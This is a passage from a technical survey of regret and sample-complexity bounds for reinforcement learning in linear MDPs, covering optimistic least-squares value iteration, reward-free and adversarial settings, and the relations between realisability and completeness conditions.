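The first inequality holds because the bonus exceeds the regression error, and the second because averaging preserves order. Where the cap applies, Q̂ₕ = H, which is at least Qₕ⋆. The result also holds for state-action pairs the learner has never visited.

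Under optimism, V̂₁ ≥ V₁⋆, so the loss in episode k is at most V̂₁(s₁) − V₁^{πₖ}(s₁), the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy. Jamieson calls Q̂ₕ − rₕ − E[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] the surplus at step h. By the Bellman equation, applied at each step, the overestimate equals the expected sum of the surpluses along the policy's path. Each surplus is a regression error plus a bonus, so it is at most twice the bonus, which the learner can compute. The loss can therefore be large only if the policy's path leads through feature directions with little data, and following that path adds data about them.

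The determinant of Λ limits how often this can happen. Adding an observation changes it by

det(Λ + φφᵀ) = det(Λ)(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

A visit with uncertainty 1 doubles the determinant, and a visit with uncertainty 0.01 raises it by 1%. With features of length at most 1, the determinant after K episodes is at most (λ + K/d)ᵈ. Taking logarithms proves a slightly sharper version of the earlier limit on the total uncertainty at one step, namely 2d log(1 + K/(λd)). For d = 10, λ = 1 and K = 10,000, this limit is about 138, whereas the total would be 10,000 if every visit had uncertainty 1.

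The square roots of the uncertainties at one step then add up to order √(dK), and multiplying by β = dH and by the H steps gives

Regret(K) of order dH · H · √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T), with T = KH.

Replacing the policy's expected path with the path it actually took adds only a term of order H√T. Jin and colleagues point out that a naive use of linear bandit algorithms would give regret exponential in H.

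Their conversion to sample complexity understates the number of episodes by a factor of H. They state that K = d³H³/ε² episodes suffice for an ε-optimal policy from a fixed initial state, but dividing their regret bound by K and setting the result equal to ε gives d³H⁴/ε² episodes, or d³H⁵/ε² transitions.

### Removing a factor of √(dH)

Jin and colleagues left the best dependence on d open and expected that a bonus based on variance could save a factor of √H. The bonus in LSVI-UCB allows for noise of size H at every step. By the total-variance argument, however, the variances along an episode add up to order H² and not H³. An algorithm can exploit this with variance-weighted regression, as in the simulator setting. Let σ² be the estimated variance of a target. The multiplier of the bonus then no longer contains H, and if it is √d, the bonuses add up to about

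√d · √(Σσ²) · √(Σ φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/σ²) ≈ √d · √(KH²) · √(dH) = d√(H³K),

where the sums run over all steps and episodes and Λ now comes from the weighted regression.

Reducing the multiplier to √d requires avoiding the large cover. Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use an idea from tabular learning and split V̂ into V⋆ and the difference V̂ − V⋆. V⋆ is unknown but does not depend on the data, so its noise needs no cover. The difference still needs one, but it shrinks as the estimates improve, so its contribution eventually becomes negligible even when multiplied by the extra factor from the cover.

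This plan is difficult because the learner fixes an observation's weight when it collects the observation, but reuses the observation in every later regression with a different V̂ each time. The weight must therefore allow for the variance of all the later differences V̂ − V⋆. Hu and colleagues tried to ensure this with an over-optimistic value function, which was supposed to lie above every later optimistic estimate. Their proof that it does contained an error, so the version of the paper presented at a 2022 conference did not establish its claimed bound. In an erratum, they acknowledge the error and credit two other groups with the first valid proofs.

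*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) makes the estimates monotone directly. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, takes the minimum of each new Q̂ and the previous one, so V̂ − V⋆ can only fall. Because V⋆ is unknown, the algorithm bounds this difference by the gap between V̂ and a pessimistic estimate, which stays below V⋆ and can only rise.

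Taking a minimum in every episode would make V̂ a combination of up to K functions, and the logarithm of the cover's size would grow in proportion to K. LSVI-UCB++ therefore updates its value functions only when the determinant of Λ has doubled at some step. This happens at most about dH log₂(1 + K/λ) times, or roughly 5,700 times in a million episodes for d = 10, H = 20 and the algorithm's setting λ = 1/H². The corrected version of Hu and colleagues' paper uses the same rule and drops the over-optimistic function.

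In *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021) had already achieved the older regret rate of √(d³H⁴K) with order dH log K policy changes. They also proved that any algorithm whose average regret tends to zero needs at least order dH/log d changes, so the number of updates in LSVI-UCB++ is close to the minimum.

Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022), in *VOQL*, kept an over-optimistic function but corrected how it is built. They estimate it by unweighted regression and add a bonus large enough to keep it above all later optimistic estimates. The multiplier on this bonus is of order d, compared with √d for the main optimistic estimate. The learner follows the main estimate until it reaches a state where the two estimates differ too much, and from there it follows the over-optimistic one for the rest of the episode. Its action can therefore depend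 on earlier states in the episode as well as the current one. The method also works for nonlinear function classes, as long as the learner cannot keep encountering state-action pairs whose values its past data leave undetermined. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later extended the approach of LSVI-UCB++ to such classes, without history-dependent policies.

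An earlier algorithm, ELEANOR, avoided the extra √d by using no bonus. It enforces optimism only at the initial state, by solving a constrained optimisation problem over all the weight vectors jointly. Agarwal and colleagues list its regret as d√(H⁴K) in the units used here, but note the optimisation makes it impractical.

The new bounds have large additional terms that do not grow with K. He and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸. Agarwal and colleagues' bound, rescaled from a total reward of at most 1 to rewards of at most 1 per step, is d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶. The table shows the effect of these terms for d = 10 and H = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. A regret bound is informative only once it falls below HK, the regret of a learner that earns no reward.

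| Algorithm | Regret bound | Falls below HK at | Falls below LSVI-UCB's bound at |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | 4 × 10⁵ episodes | – |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | 10¹⁶ episodes | 5 × 10²⁶ episodes |
| VOQL | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ | 3 × 10¹² episodes | 3 × 10¹⁹ episodes |

The bounds with the optimal rate are therefore smaller than the 2019 bound only when the number of episodes K is unrealistically large. The newer algorithms may still perform much better than their bounds.

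### Checking the lower bound

Both groups compare their results with a lower bound of order d√(H³K) from a 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues on linear mixture MDPs. A bound for that model does not automatically apply to linear MDPs, and the usual hard examples for linear bandits violate the restriction on features. However, an explicit example shows that the rate is still correct for linear MDPs.

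Let there be a waiting state x, which gives no reward, and a goal state g, which gives a reward of 1 at every step and which the agent never leaves. An action in x is a list a of d − 2 signs, each 1 or −1. At step h it leads to g with probability 1/H + ⟨vₕ, a⟩ and otherwise leaves the agent in x. Every coordinate of the unknown vector vₕ is either Δ or −Δ. The features are

φ(x, a) = (1, a/√(d−2), 0)/√2 and φ(g, ·) = (0, 0, 1).

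The transitions are linear in these features. The measures are

μₕ(g) = (√2/H, √(2(d−2)) vₕ, 1) and μₕ(x) = (√2(1 − 1/H), −√(2(d−2)) vₕ, 0).

They sum to (√2, 0, 1), whose inner product with every feature vector is 1, so the example satisfies the restriction. The constant first coordinate makes this possible.

The best action matches every sign of vₕ. A learner can tell whether a coordinate of vₕ is Δ or −Δ only from how often the learner reaches g, which happens about once in H attempts. Each attempt provides information of order HΔ² about the sign, so K attempts are too few to determine the sign if Δ is a small multiple of 1/√(HK). For some choice of the vectors vₕ, the learner then gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong.

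During the first half of an episode, each wrong sign reduces the chance of reaching g by 2Δ and so costs reward of order ΔH. The agent is still in x at those steps with at least constant probability. Adding up over d coordinates, H steps and K episodes gives

d · H · K · ΔH ≈ dKH²/√(HK) = d√(H³K).

The probabilities are valid once K is at least of order d²H, which is a few thousand episodes for d = 10 and H = 20. The known upper and lower bounds therefore differ between this value of K and the very large values in the table. The example has 2^{d−2} actions, and smaller regret may be possible when there are few actions.

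### Exploring before the reward is known

A designer may want to try several reward functions without collecting new data for each. In reward-free exploration, the learner first gathers episodes without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function that is linear in φ and must output a good policy for it from the stored data. The data must therefore suffice for every such reward function.

LSVI-UCB can be adapted to do this, because its bonus depends only on φ and Λ. During exploration, the learner uses the bonus divided by H as the reward. Policies that visit poorly known directions then have the highest value, so running LSVI-UCB on this artificial reward leads the learner to those directions. Once the learner receives the real reward, it runs optimistic least-squares value iteration one last time on all the data.

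The number of episodes needed follows from the regret proof. The bonuses shrink as data accumulate, so the most that any policy could earn from the final artificial reward is at most the average of the learner's optimistic estimates over the K episodes, which is of order √(d³H⁴/K). The loss of the final policy is at most twice the expected sum of bonuses along its path, and undoing the division by H gives a loss of order √(d³H⁶/K). About d³H⁶/ε² episodes are therefore enough. Wang, Du, Yang and Salakhutdinov proved this bound in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). With LSVI-UCB, a learner that knows the reward from the start needs d³H⁴/ε² episodes, which is smaller by a factor of H².

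Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues reduced the number of episodes to d²H⁵/ε² in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Their algorithm targets particular feature directions, and the number of episodes it needs for each depends on how often any policy can reach that direction. They also proved that some linear MDPs require order d²H²/ε² episodes even when the learner knows the reward in advance. Not knowing the reward therefore does not worsen the dependence on d, whereas in tabular MDPs it increases the required number of episodes by a factor of S. For d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 1, the 2020 bound gives 6.4 × 10¹⁰ episodes and the 2022 bound 3.2 × 10⁸.

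### Fewer rewards, less memory

LSVI-UCB uses a reward after every action, but a person who judges a robot or a self-driving car may only rate whole stretches of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs in which the learner receives one signal for each of m equal segments of an episode. The signal is either a noisy total of the segment's rewards or a yes-or-no answer that is more likely to be yes when the total is high.

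When the learner knows the transitions, the number of segments makes almost no difference with totals. The regret is of order d√(HK) for every m, and Liu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. With yes-or-no answers it matters a great deal, because their lower bound is of order

exp(H r_max/(2m)) · d√(Km),

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. If a segment's total is far from zero, the answer is almost always the same and tells the learner very little. For H = 20 and r_max = 1, the factor exp(H r_max/(2m))√m is about 22,000 with one segment, 17 with five and 7 with twenty.

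Unknown transitions make the algorithm harder to design. The learner observes only the sum of rewards over each segment, so its uncertainty about rewards applies to whole segments, while value iteration needs a bonus for each state-action pair. Liu and colleagues avoid a reward bonus by sampling the reward vector from a distribution based on the data, and they use optimistic value iteration for the transitions. When feedback consists of these sums, the regret is of order d^{5/2}H²√K if r_max and λ are constants. This is a factor of d above the bound for LSVI-UCB, which uses individual rewards.

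Computation is the other practical limit. LSVI-UCB re-evaluates all earlier next states in every episode, so it takes time of order d²AHK² and must store the features of every action available in those states. With d = 10, A = 10, H = 20 and a million episodes, it stores about 2 × 10⁹ numbers and performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. LSVI-UCB++ re-evaluates old states only when it updates its value functions, so its time is of order d⁴H³AK, or 8 × 10¹⁴ operations in the same example. It is faster than LSVI-UCB whenever K exceeds d²H².

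In *Efficient, Low-Regret, Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, John, Maniu and colleagues (2024) reduce memory use by alternating between periods when the learner updates its estimates and periods when it discards new samples. They prove that regret still grows more slowly than K when the learning periods have a fixed length. A second version sets the length according to how much the regression matrix is still changing. In experiments on synthetic problems and a real-world benchmark they converted to linear form, both versions used less memory and time than LSVI-UCB without a large increase in regret.

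## Assumptions that every policy explores, and how they were removed

The regret bound for LSVI-UCB depends on two properties of its setting. The environment resets after every episode, so a mistake loses at most H in reward, and the reward function stays fixed, so old data remain useful. The first property fails when a learner runs forever without resets, and the second fails when an adversary changes the losses between episodes. Many early algorithms for these two problems relied on the assumption that policies explore the feature space without an added exploration mechanism.

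### Uniform mixing and uniformly excited features

Wei and colleagues state both assumptions formally. Let P^π ν be the distribution of the state one step after it had distribution ν, when the agent follows π. Under uniform mixing there is a constant t_mix ≥ 1 such that, for every policy π and all distributions ν₁ and ν₂,

‖P^π ν₁ − P^π ν₂‖ ≤ e^{−1/t_mix} ‖ν₁ − ν₂‖,

where the norm is total variation. Every policy then forgets its starting state at an exponential rate and settles into a long-run distribution. Under uniformly excited features, there is also a constant σ > 0 such that the long-run average of φφᵀ has smallest eigenvalue at least σ, again for every policy. With features of length at most 1, σ cannot exceed 1/d.

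The second assumption can exclude even the best policy. In the running example, with features (1, x)/√2, suppose the agent can choose any x between −½ and ½ in both states. The chance of moving to a is then always between ¼ and ¾, so each step at least halves the distance between two starting distributions, and the process mixes uniformly. The reward is (1+x)/2, so the best policy always picks x = ½. Its features never vary, so the average of φφᵀ has rank 1 and its smallest eigenvalue is zero. Picking x = −½ one time in ten raises the eigenvalue to about 0.04, but lowers the average reward by 0.05 per step for as long as the policy runs.

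If x can range from −1 to 1, uniform mixing also fails, because an agent that picks x = 1 in a and x = −1 in b never leaves its starting state. With tabular features, a single state with two actions violates the second assumption, since a deterministic policy never takes one of the actions. The assumption can hold only if the environment makes the features vary under every policy, for example if a offers only values of x above ¼ and b only values below −¼.

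### Average reward when every policy explores

Without resets or discounting, the natural measure of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Regret over T steps is the sum of J⋆ − r_t, where J⋆ is the best possible average and r_t is the reward at step t.

Politex, AAPI and MDP-Exp2 rely on both assumptions. All three are policy optimisation algorithms, which change a policy gradually instead of computing a new one from scratch. The learner follows a policy for a stretch of time called an epoch, estimates its action values, and shifts probability towards actions with high estimates. In each state, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of its past estimates, where η is a small step size. No exploration bonus steers the learner towards new feature directions, so the data for each regression has to come from the policy being evaluated. Excited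 features guarantee that this data is sufficient, and mixing lets the learner treat stretches of data as nearly independent if it leaves gaps between them.

The regret depends on the length of an epoch. If the learner keeps each policy for B steps, its estimates are off by about 1/√B, which adds about T/√B to the regret over T steps. It also makes only T/B updates, so exponential weights adds regret of order B√(T/B) = √(BT). Both terms are T^{3/4} when B = √T, which gives the rate of Politex. AAPI improved this to T^{2/3}.

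MDP-Exp2, by Wei and colleagues, has regret of order √(t_mix³T)/σ. Its epoch length depends on d, t_mix and σ but hardly on T, so its estimates stay noisy. But they are almost unbiased, and the noise averages out over many epochs. The bound depends on d through 1/σ, which is at least of order d. Because σ is a smallest eigenvalue, it also depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Linear transitions in place of exploration

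Some condition on the environment is unavoidable here, because a learner without resets could otherwise enter a bad state and never get out. Wei and colleagues replace both exploration assumptions with a Bellman optimality equation for average rewards:

J⋆ + q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[v⋆(s′)], with v⋆(s) = maxₐ q⋆(s, a).

The equation has a single J⋆ for all states, so the learner can recover from any mistake. The function v⋆ measures the relative advantage of starting in each state, and its span sp(v⋆), the largest value minus the smallest, limits how much reward one bad transition can lose. With finitely many states, the equation holds in every weakly communicating MDP, meaning one where some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

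If the MDP is also linear, q⋆ is linear in φ, and optimism can direct exploration. Wei and colleagues give two algorithms based on this. The first, FOPO, fits a weight vector w by regression. The regression targets depend on w through the values of next states, and there is no last step from which to work backwards, so FOPO looks for a w that the regression returns when its targets are computed from that same w. Among all solutions that fit the data to within a confidence width, it picks the one with the highest average reward. Its regret is of order sp(v⋆)√(d³T), but the constraint is not convex, and a brute-force search takes time that grows like T^d.

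OLSVI.FH avoids the circularity by dividing time into artificial episodes of H steps and running optimistic least-squares value iteration on them. Planning only to the end of each episode adds about sp(v⋆)/H to the regret per step, or T sp(v⋆)/H in total. Because values within an episode can reach H, the bonuses scale with H and add about H√(d³T) more. Choosing H to balance the two terms gives regret of order √(sp(v⋆)) (dT)^{3/4}. The algorithm is efficient, but its regret has the same exponent in T as Politex's.

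| Algorithm | Regret in T | Efficient | Condition on exploration | Condition on linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politex | T^{3/4} | yes | mixing, excited features | values of every policy |
| AAPI | T^{2/3} | yes | mixing, excited features | values of every policy |
| MDP-Exp2 | √T | yes | mixing, excited features | values of every policy |
| FOPO | √T | no | Bellman optimality equation | transitions and rewards |
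| OLSVI.FH | T^{3/4} | yes | Bellman optimality equation | transitions and rewards |

Wei and colleagues call the two sets of assumptions incomparable because each is weaker in one respect. Uniform mixing implies the Bellman optimality equation, so FOPO and OLSVI.FH make the weaker assumption about the environment's dynamics. But MDP-Exp2 assumes only that each policy's action values are linear, which can be true even when the transitions are not linear. Wei and colleagues cite a queueing network as a practical example.

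### Efficient √T regret

Wei and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve √T regret assuming only linear transitions. Hong, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, gave an algorithm that achieves this regret in polynomial time, but its running time grows with the number of states. Hong and Tewari removed that dependence in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*.

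Both algorithms solve a discounted problem with γ close to 1. The discounted optimum, multiplied by 1−γ, differs from J⋆ by at most (1−γ)sp(v⋆), so γ = 1 − 1/√T adds only sp(v⋆)√T to the regret. Discounted values can then be as large as √T, and bonuses of that size would make the regret bound useless. But the optimal discounted values differ between states by at most 2sp(v⋆), so the learner can clip its estimates at 2sp(v⋆) above their minimum, which makes the bonuses proportional to sp(v⋆).

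The 2024 algorithm was slow because it had to find the minimum over all states. Hong and Tewari instead use the minimum over the states visited so far. This minimum can change at every step, and regression can magnify the resulting small changes in the clipping. In the running example with λ = 1, if half of 10,000 observations are at x = 0.01 and half at x = −0.01, raising the targets at 0.01 by Δ and lowering those at −0.01 by Δ raises the prediction at x = 1 by about 33Δ. Hong and Tewari therefore also clip each new action-value function to keep it close to the previous two.

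The resulting regret is of order sp(v⋆)√(d³T), the same as for FOPO, if the learner knows sp(v⋆) or an upper bound on it. The listed lower bound is d√(sp(v⋆)T), which is smaller by a factor of √(d sp(v⋆)). The algorithm is efficient only in a relative sense, since its running time is of order T³d²A, or 10²¹ operations for a million steps with d = A = 10.

The gap in T reopens when the agent must also keep a second long-run average, such as a safety score, above a threshold. The usual method adds this score to the reward with a multiplier that rises when the agent violates the constraint, so the reward used for planning keeps changing. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, proved a rate of T^{2/3} for linear MDPs with an efficient algorithm, improving on the previous best of T^{3/4}. Adjusting the multiplier once per artificial episode contributes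 a term of √(HT), and balancing this against the T/H from cutting time into episodes gives T^{2/3}. Yu, Bae and Lee (September 2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, reached √T efficiently by making the accumulated violation part of the state, which keeps the reward function fixed, but their proof covers only the tabular case.

### Changing losses and the warm-up phase

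In an adversarial linear MDP, the learner again acts in episodes of H steps, and the transitions are linear and fixed. An adversary chooses a loss function for each of the K episodes in advance. Every loss function is linear in φ, with its own unknown coefficients. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Under full information, the learner sees the whole loss function after each episode, whereas under bandit feedback it sees only the losses along its own path.

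Policy optimisation suits this problem, unlike LSVI-UCB, which uses old rewards to estimate new ones. The regret is a weighted sum of the regrets from choosing actions in each state that the best policy visits, where an action's loss is its current action value. Exponential weights keep the regret in each state small even when the losses change arbitrarily.

With full information, only the transitions are hard to learn. Sherman, Cohen, Koren and Mansour, in *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024), achieved √K regret in this case, and also for fixed losses with bandit feedback. Their algorithm starts with a warm-up phase of reward-free exploration so that it can later avoid capping its action-value estimates. Each policy depends on the sum of all earlier estimates. A sum of linear functions is linear, so d numbers describe the regression part of that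 sum however many episodes have passed. But estimates from scarce data can lie far outside the possible range, and capping each one, as LSVI-UCB does, destroys the linearity. A sum of k capped functions takes k weight vectors to describe, so the covering number grows too fast. LSVI-UCB++ avoids the same problem by updating rarely. After the warm-up, the data cover every direction that policies reach with appreciable probability, so the estimates there stay bounded without a cap. The remaining states matter too little to affect the rate.

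Cassel and Rosenberg, in *Warm-Up Free Policy Optimization* (2024), keep the estimates bounded from the first episode by multiplying each feature vector by a factor that is close to 1 where φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is small and falls smoothly towards 0 where it is large. Directions with little data then contribute almost nothing to the estimates. The scaling distorts the values in those directions, but the determinant argument bounds the total uncertainty the learner can encounter. The regret remains of order √K and depends less strongly on d and H than with the warm-up.

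### Bandit feedback and the smallest eigenvalue

With bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate each loss function from a single path. The standard estimate multiplies the observed loss by Σ⁻¹φ, where Σ is now the average of φφᵀ under the learner's policy. This estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. If the policy visits some coordinate direction once in a thousand episodes, the estimate for that coordinate is a thousand times the loss in that episode and zero in the others. Early work limited the noise by assuming a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

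Sublinear regret does not require the assumption that every policy explores. In 2021, Luo, Wei and Lee proved a rate of K^{14/15} without it and without a simulator, and others later improved this to K^{8/9}. The assumption did allow a faster rate. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Adversarial MDPs via Linear Optimization*, obtained K^{4/5} while assuming only that some policy has a feature covariance matrix with smallest eigenvalue at least λ_min. The leading term of their bound does not contain λ_min, but the full bound has an additional term polynomial in 1/λ_min, which can be arbitrarily large.

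Kong and colleagues describe each policy π by its vector φ^π of expected features at all H steps. The expected loss of π is linear in this vector, so the problem becomes a linear bandit in dH dimensions in which each policy is an action. Because φ^π depends on the unknown transitions, the learner first explores until it can estimate φ^π for all policies at once, then runs a bandit algorithm. Kong and colleagues need λ_min for the exploration phase because transition probabilities estimated by regression can be negative or fail to add up to 1, and chaining them over H steps can produce huge errors unless the data cover every direction.

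Also in 2023, Sherman, Koren and Mansour achieved K^{6/7} regret with an efficient algorithm and no eigenvalue assumption. Their policy optimisation method adds exploration bonuses to the action values and computes their long-run effect by optimistic least-squares evaluation. The policy then moves towards poorly known directions when they are worth exploring, so no single policy has to cover them all.

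Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, showed that √K regret is possible. They keep the bandit formulation but drop the separate exploration phase. They require their estimates of how often a policy visits each state to form a valid probability distribution, which prevents the huge errors even when data are scarce. The learner can then estimate φ^π while it plays, so it learns accurate estimates for the policies it uses often and spends no effort on learning bad policies accurately. But the algorithm searches over a discretised set of states whose size is exponential in d, H and the number of actions, and over exponentially many policies.

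Liu, Wei and Zimmert also gave an efficient policy optimisation method with a rate of K^{3/4}. It combines Sherman and colleagues' warm-up phase with an update rule more stable than exponential weights. The learner keeps each policy fixed for about √K episodes to estimate Σ for that policy, so it makes about √K updates. The regret is then of order √(K · √K) = K^{3/4}, by the same arithmetic as for Politex.

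### Efficient √K regret in 2026

*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, October 2026) made the bandit approach efficient. Its algorithm keeps a convex set that contains every achievable vector φ^π, instead of listing policies. The set starts as a large ball. In each episode, a bandit algorithm proposes 2dH target points in the set, and the learner tries to express each one as an average of the vectors φ^π of different policies. For example, if a target lies midway between the vectors of two policies, the learner can play each policy half the time.

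To build such an average, the learner repeatedly looks for the policy that would move the current average furthest towards the target. This is an ordinary planning problem with a known linear loss, which optimistic least-squares value iteration can solve with past data. There are two possible outcomes:

- The average comes close to the target, and the learner obtains a list of policies with a bound on the remaining error.
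- Even under optimistic estimates, no policy makes enough progress. The target is then not achievable, and the learner cuts it off from the set with a hyperplane.

Once all the targets have passed, the learner picks one at random and plays a random policy from its list.

The error bounds replace λ_min. Each bound is proportional to the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the paths of the listed policies. The learner plays those policies, so a large error leads to data that reduce it, and the squared errors over all episodes sum to order d⁶H⁵. A correction to the loss estimates compensates for the mismatch between the target and what the learner plays. The expected regret is of order d⁵H^{9/2}√K. The learner needs to see only the total loss of each episode.

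A second efficient algorithm followed in November, in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It uses policy optimisation without freezing the policy. The learner evaluates the policy of episode k with data from later episodes, although the policy has changed by then. It accepts each later path with a probability proportional to the old policy's probability of choosing the path's actions, divided by the new policy's. The unknown transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, and the accepted paths have the same distribution as paths of the old policy. The method works as long as the policy changes slowly, so the learner feeds each estimate into its updates in small pieces, as if the feedback had arrived late.

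Kulkarni and colleagues deal with rare directions by sorting features into regions. The learner takes the features seen in the last √K episodes and repeatedly removes those that point in unusual directions, until the rest fit in an ellipsoid where every direction is common. At least half the features always remain. The learner then repeats the procedure on the removed features, which gives order log K regions. Rescaling each region by its own average of φφᵀ makes the smallest eigenvalue at least a quarter of the region's share of visits. A bonus accounts for the few features left over. No policy needs to cover all directions, and the regret is of order d³H⁴√K with high probability.

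The table compares the bounds for d = 10 and H = 20, ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. The last column shows when each bound falls below HK and becomes informative.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Efficient | Below HK at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues (also assumes λ_min > 0) | d^{7/5}H^{12/5}K^{4/5} | no | 10¹⁶ episodes |
| Sherman, Koren and Mansour | dH²K^{6/7} + d^{3/2}H⁴K^{5/7} | yes | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
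| Liu, Wei and Zimmert, bandit method | d^{7/2}H^{7/2}√K | no | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Liu, Wei and Zimmert, policy optimisation | d^{3/2}H³K^{3/4} | yes | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Liu, Wei and Zhou | d⁵H^{9/2}√K | yes | 10¹⁹ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | d³H⁴√K | yes | 6 × 10¹³ |

For these values of d and H, the October bound falls below the older K^{3/4} bound only after about 6 × 10²¹ episodes. The November bound falls below it after about 2 × 10¹¹, when neither of the two is informative yet. The October and November bounds are both still far above the lower bound of order d√(H³K), which holds even when the losses are fixed.

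## Weaker conditions: when only the value functions are linear

In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in φ. This seems to be more than a learner needs, since an agent that knows Q⋆ can act optimally without knowing the transitions. Methods such as Politex and MDP-Exp2 assume only that the action values of every policy are linear. Whether linear value functions are enough depends on which ones are linear and how the learner gets its data. Under some conditions a learner needs few samples, but no known algorithm can process them in a reasonable time.

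### The conditions

The weakest condition is q\*-realisability, which requires that at each step h there is a vector θₕ such that Qₕ⋆(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩ for every state-action pair. Under q^π-realisability, the action values of every policy have this form, with a weight vector that may depend on the policy.

Linear Bellman completeness concerns the Bellman optimality update. For every weight vector w there must be another vector w′ such that every pair satisfies

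rₕ(s, a) + E[maxₐ′ ⟨φ(s′, a′), w⟩] = ⟨φ(s, a), w′⟩.

If no w′ satisfies this exactly, one can choose the w′ that minimises the largest difference between the two sides. The inherent Bellman error is the largest value of this minimum over all w in a bounded set, and it is zero under completeness.

A linear MDP satisfies all these conditions. q^π-realisability implies q\*-realisability, because the optimal policy is one of the policies. Jamieson gives a short proof that completeness also implies q\*-realisability. The proof starts with the zero function after the last step and applies the update repeatedly. This produces the optimal action values, each of which is linear by completeness.

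### Three small counterexamples

Three examples, each with two steps and a single feature, show that none of these implications holds in reverse. In each one, the agent starts in state s, where action L leads to state u and action R leads to state v. The feature equals 1 for both actions.

| Example | Rewards of L and R | Actions in u (feature, reward) | Actions in v (feature, reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
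| A | 0 and ½ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| B | 0 and 0 | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (1, 1) or (0, 0) |
| C | ½ and ½ | (1, ½) | (1, ½) |

Example A is q^π-realisable but not complete. L earns 0 and then 1, and R earns ½ and then ½, so both have value 1, and a weight of 1 is correct at both steps. But the Bellman update of the zero function is the reward, which is 0 for L and ½ for R, and no linear function can match both because L and R have the same feature. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) uses a similar example.

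Example B is complete but not q^π-realisable. For any weight w, the best value in both u and v is max(w, 0), so the update is linear with w′ = max(w, 0). A policy that picks the rewarding action in u and the other action in v has value 1 for L and 0 for R, although L and R both have feature 1.

Linear-quadratic control is a practical case of this kind. The next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and rewards are quadratic. If an action-value function is quadratic and concave in the action, maximising over actions gives a quadratic function of the state. The update therefore preserves quadratic functions of this type, but an irregular policy can have a value function that is not quadratic.

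Both A and B are q\*-realisable, so q\*-realisability implies neither of the other conditions. It can also hold when both of those conditions fail, for example if each of the two states in A has a second action with feature 0 and reward 0.

In Example C, every policy earns 1 in total, and the update of any w at the first step is ½ + w, so completeness and q^π-realisability both hold. The transitions are still not linear, because L and R have the same feature but lead to different states. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) correctly states that completeness and q^π-realisability do not imply each other, but wrongly claims that the MDPs satisfying both are exactly the linear MDPs.

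Completeness also differs from the other conditions in that adding features can break it, as Che notes. Extra features cannot break realisability or linear transitions, since the learner can give them zero weight. Suppose Example C gains a second feature at the second step, equal to 1 in u and 0 in v. The update of (w₁, w₂) is then ½ + w₁ + w₂ for L and ½ + w₁ for R, so it is no longer linear in the first-step feature.

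### When linear transitions are necessary

Propositions in two of the 2019 papers seem to rule out conditions much weaker than linear transitions. Jin and colleagues prove that transitions must be linear if the update for every policy preserves linearity and every state has two actions with different features.

The proposition needs both conditions. In Example C, the update for every policy preserves linearity, but no state offers two different features. In Example B, both possible next states offer two different features and the optimality update preserves linearity, but the update for some policies does not. The proposition does not show that value iteration needs linear transitions, because value iteration uses only the optimality update.

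Yang and Wang make a stronger claim about that update in Proposition 2 of their simulator paper. Let F be the set of all linear combinations of the reward function r and the coordinates of φ. They state that the update maps F into itself if and only if the transitions are linear in φ. One direction is correct, since linear transitions do imply closure.

Closure does not imply linear transitions. Let φ = 1 at every state-action pair, and let the reward be the same constant r everywhere. F then consists of the constant functions, and the update turns a constant c into r + γc, which is also constant. Closure therefore holds for any transitions, but the transitions are linear in φ only if every pair has the same next-state distribution.

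The error is in a matrix inversion in Yang and Wang's appendix. They choose functions Q₁, …, Q_k in F and let A be the matrix whose columns are the state values maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a). Closure gives an equation for PA, where P is the transition matrix, and they solve it for P by multiplying by Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. But AAᵀ has one row and one column per state, so its inverse exists only if the columns of A span all functions of the state. The proposition does not assume this. In the counterexample every column of A is constant, so AAᵀ has rank 1.

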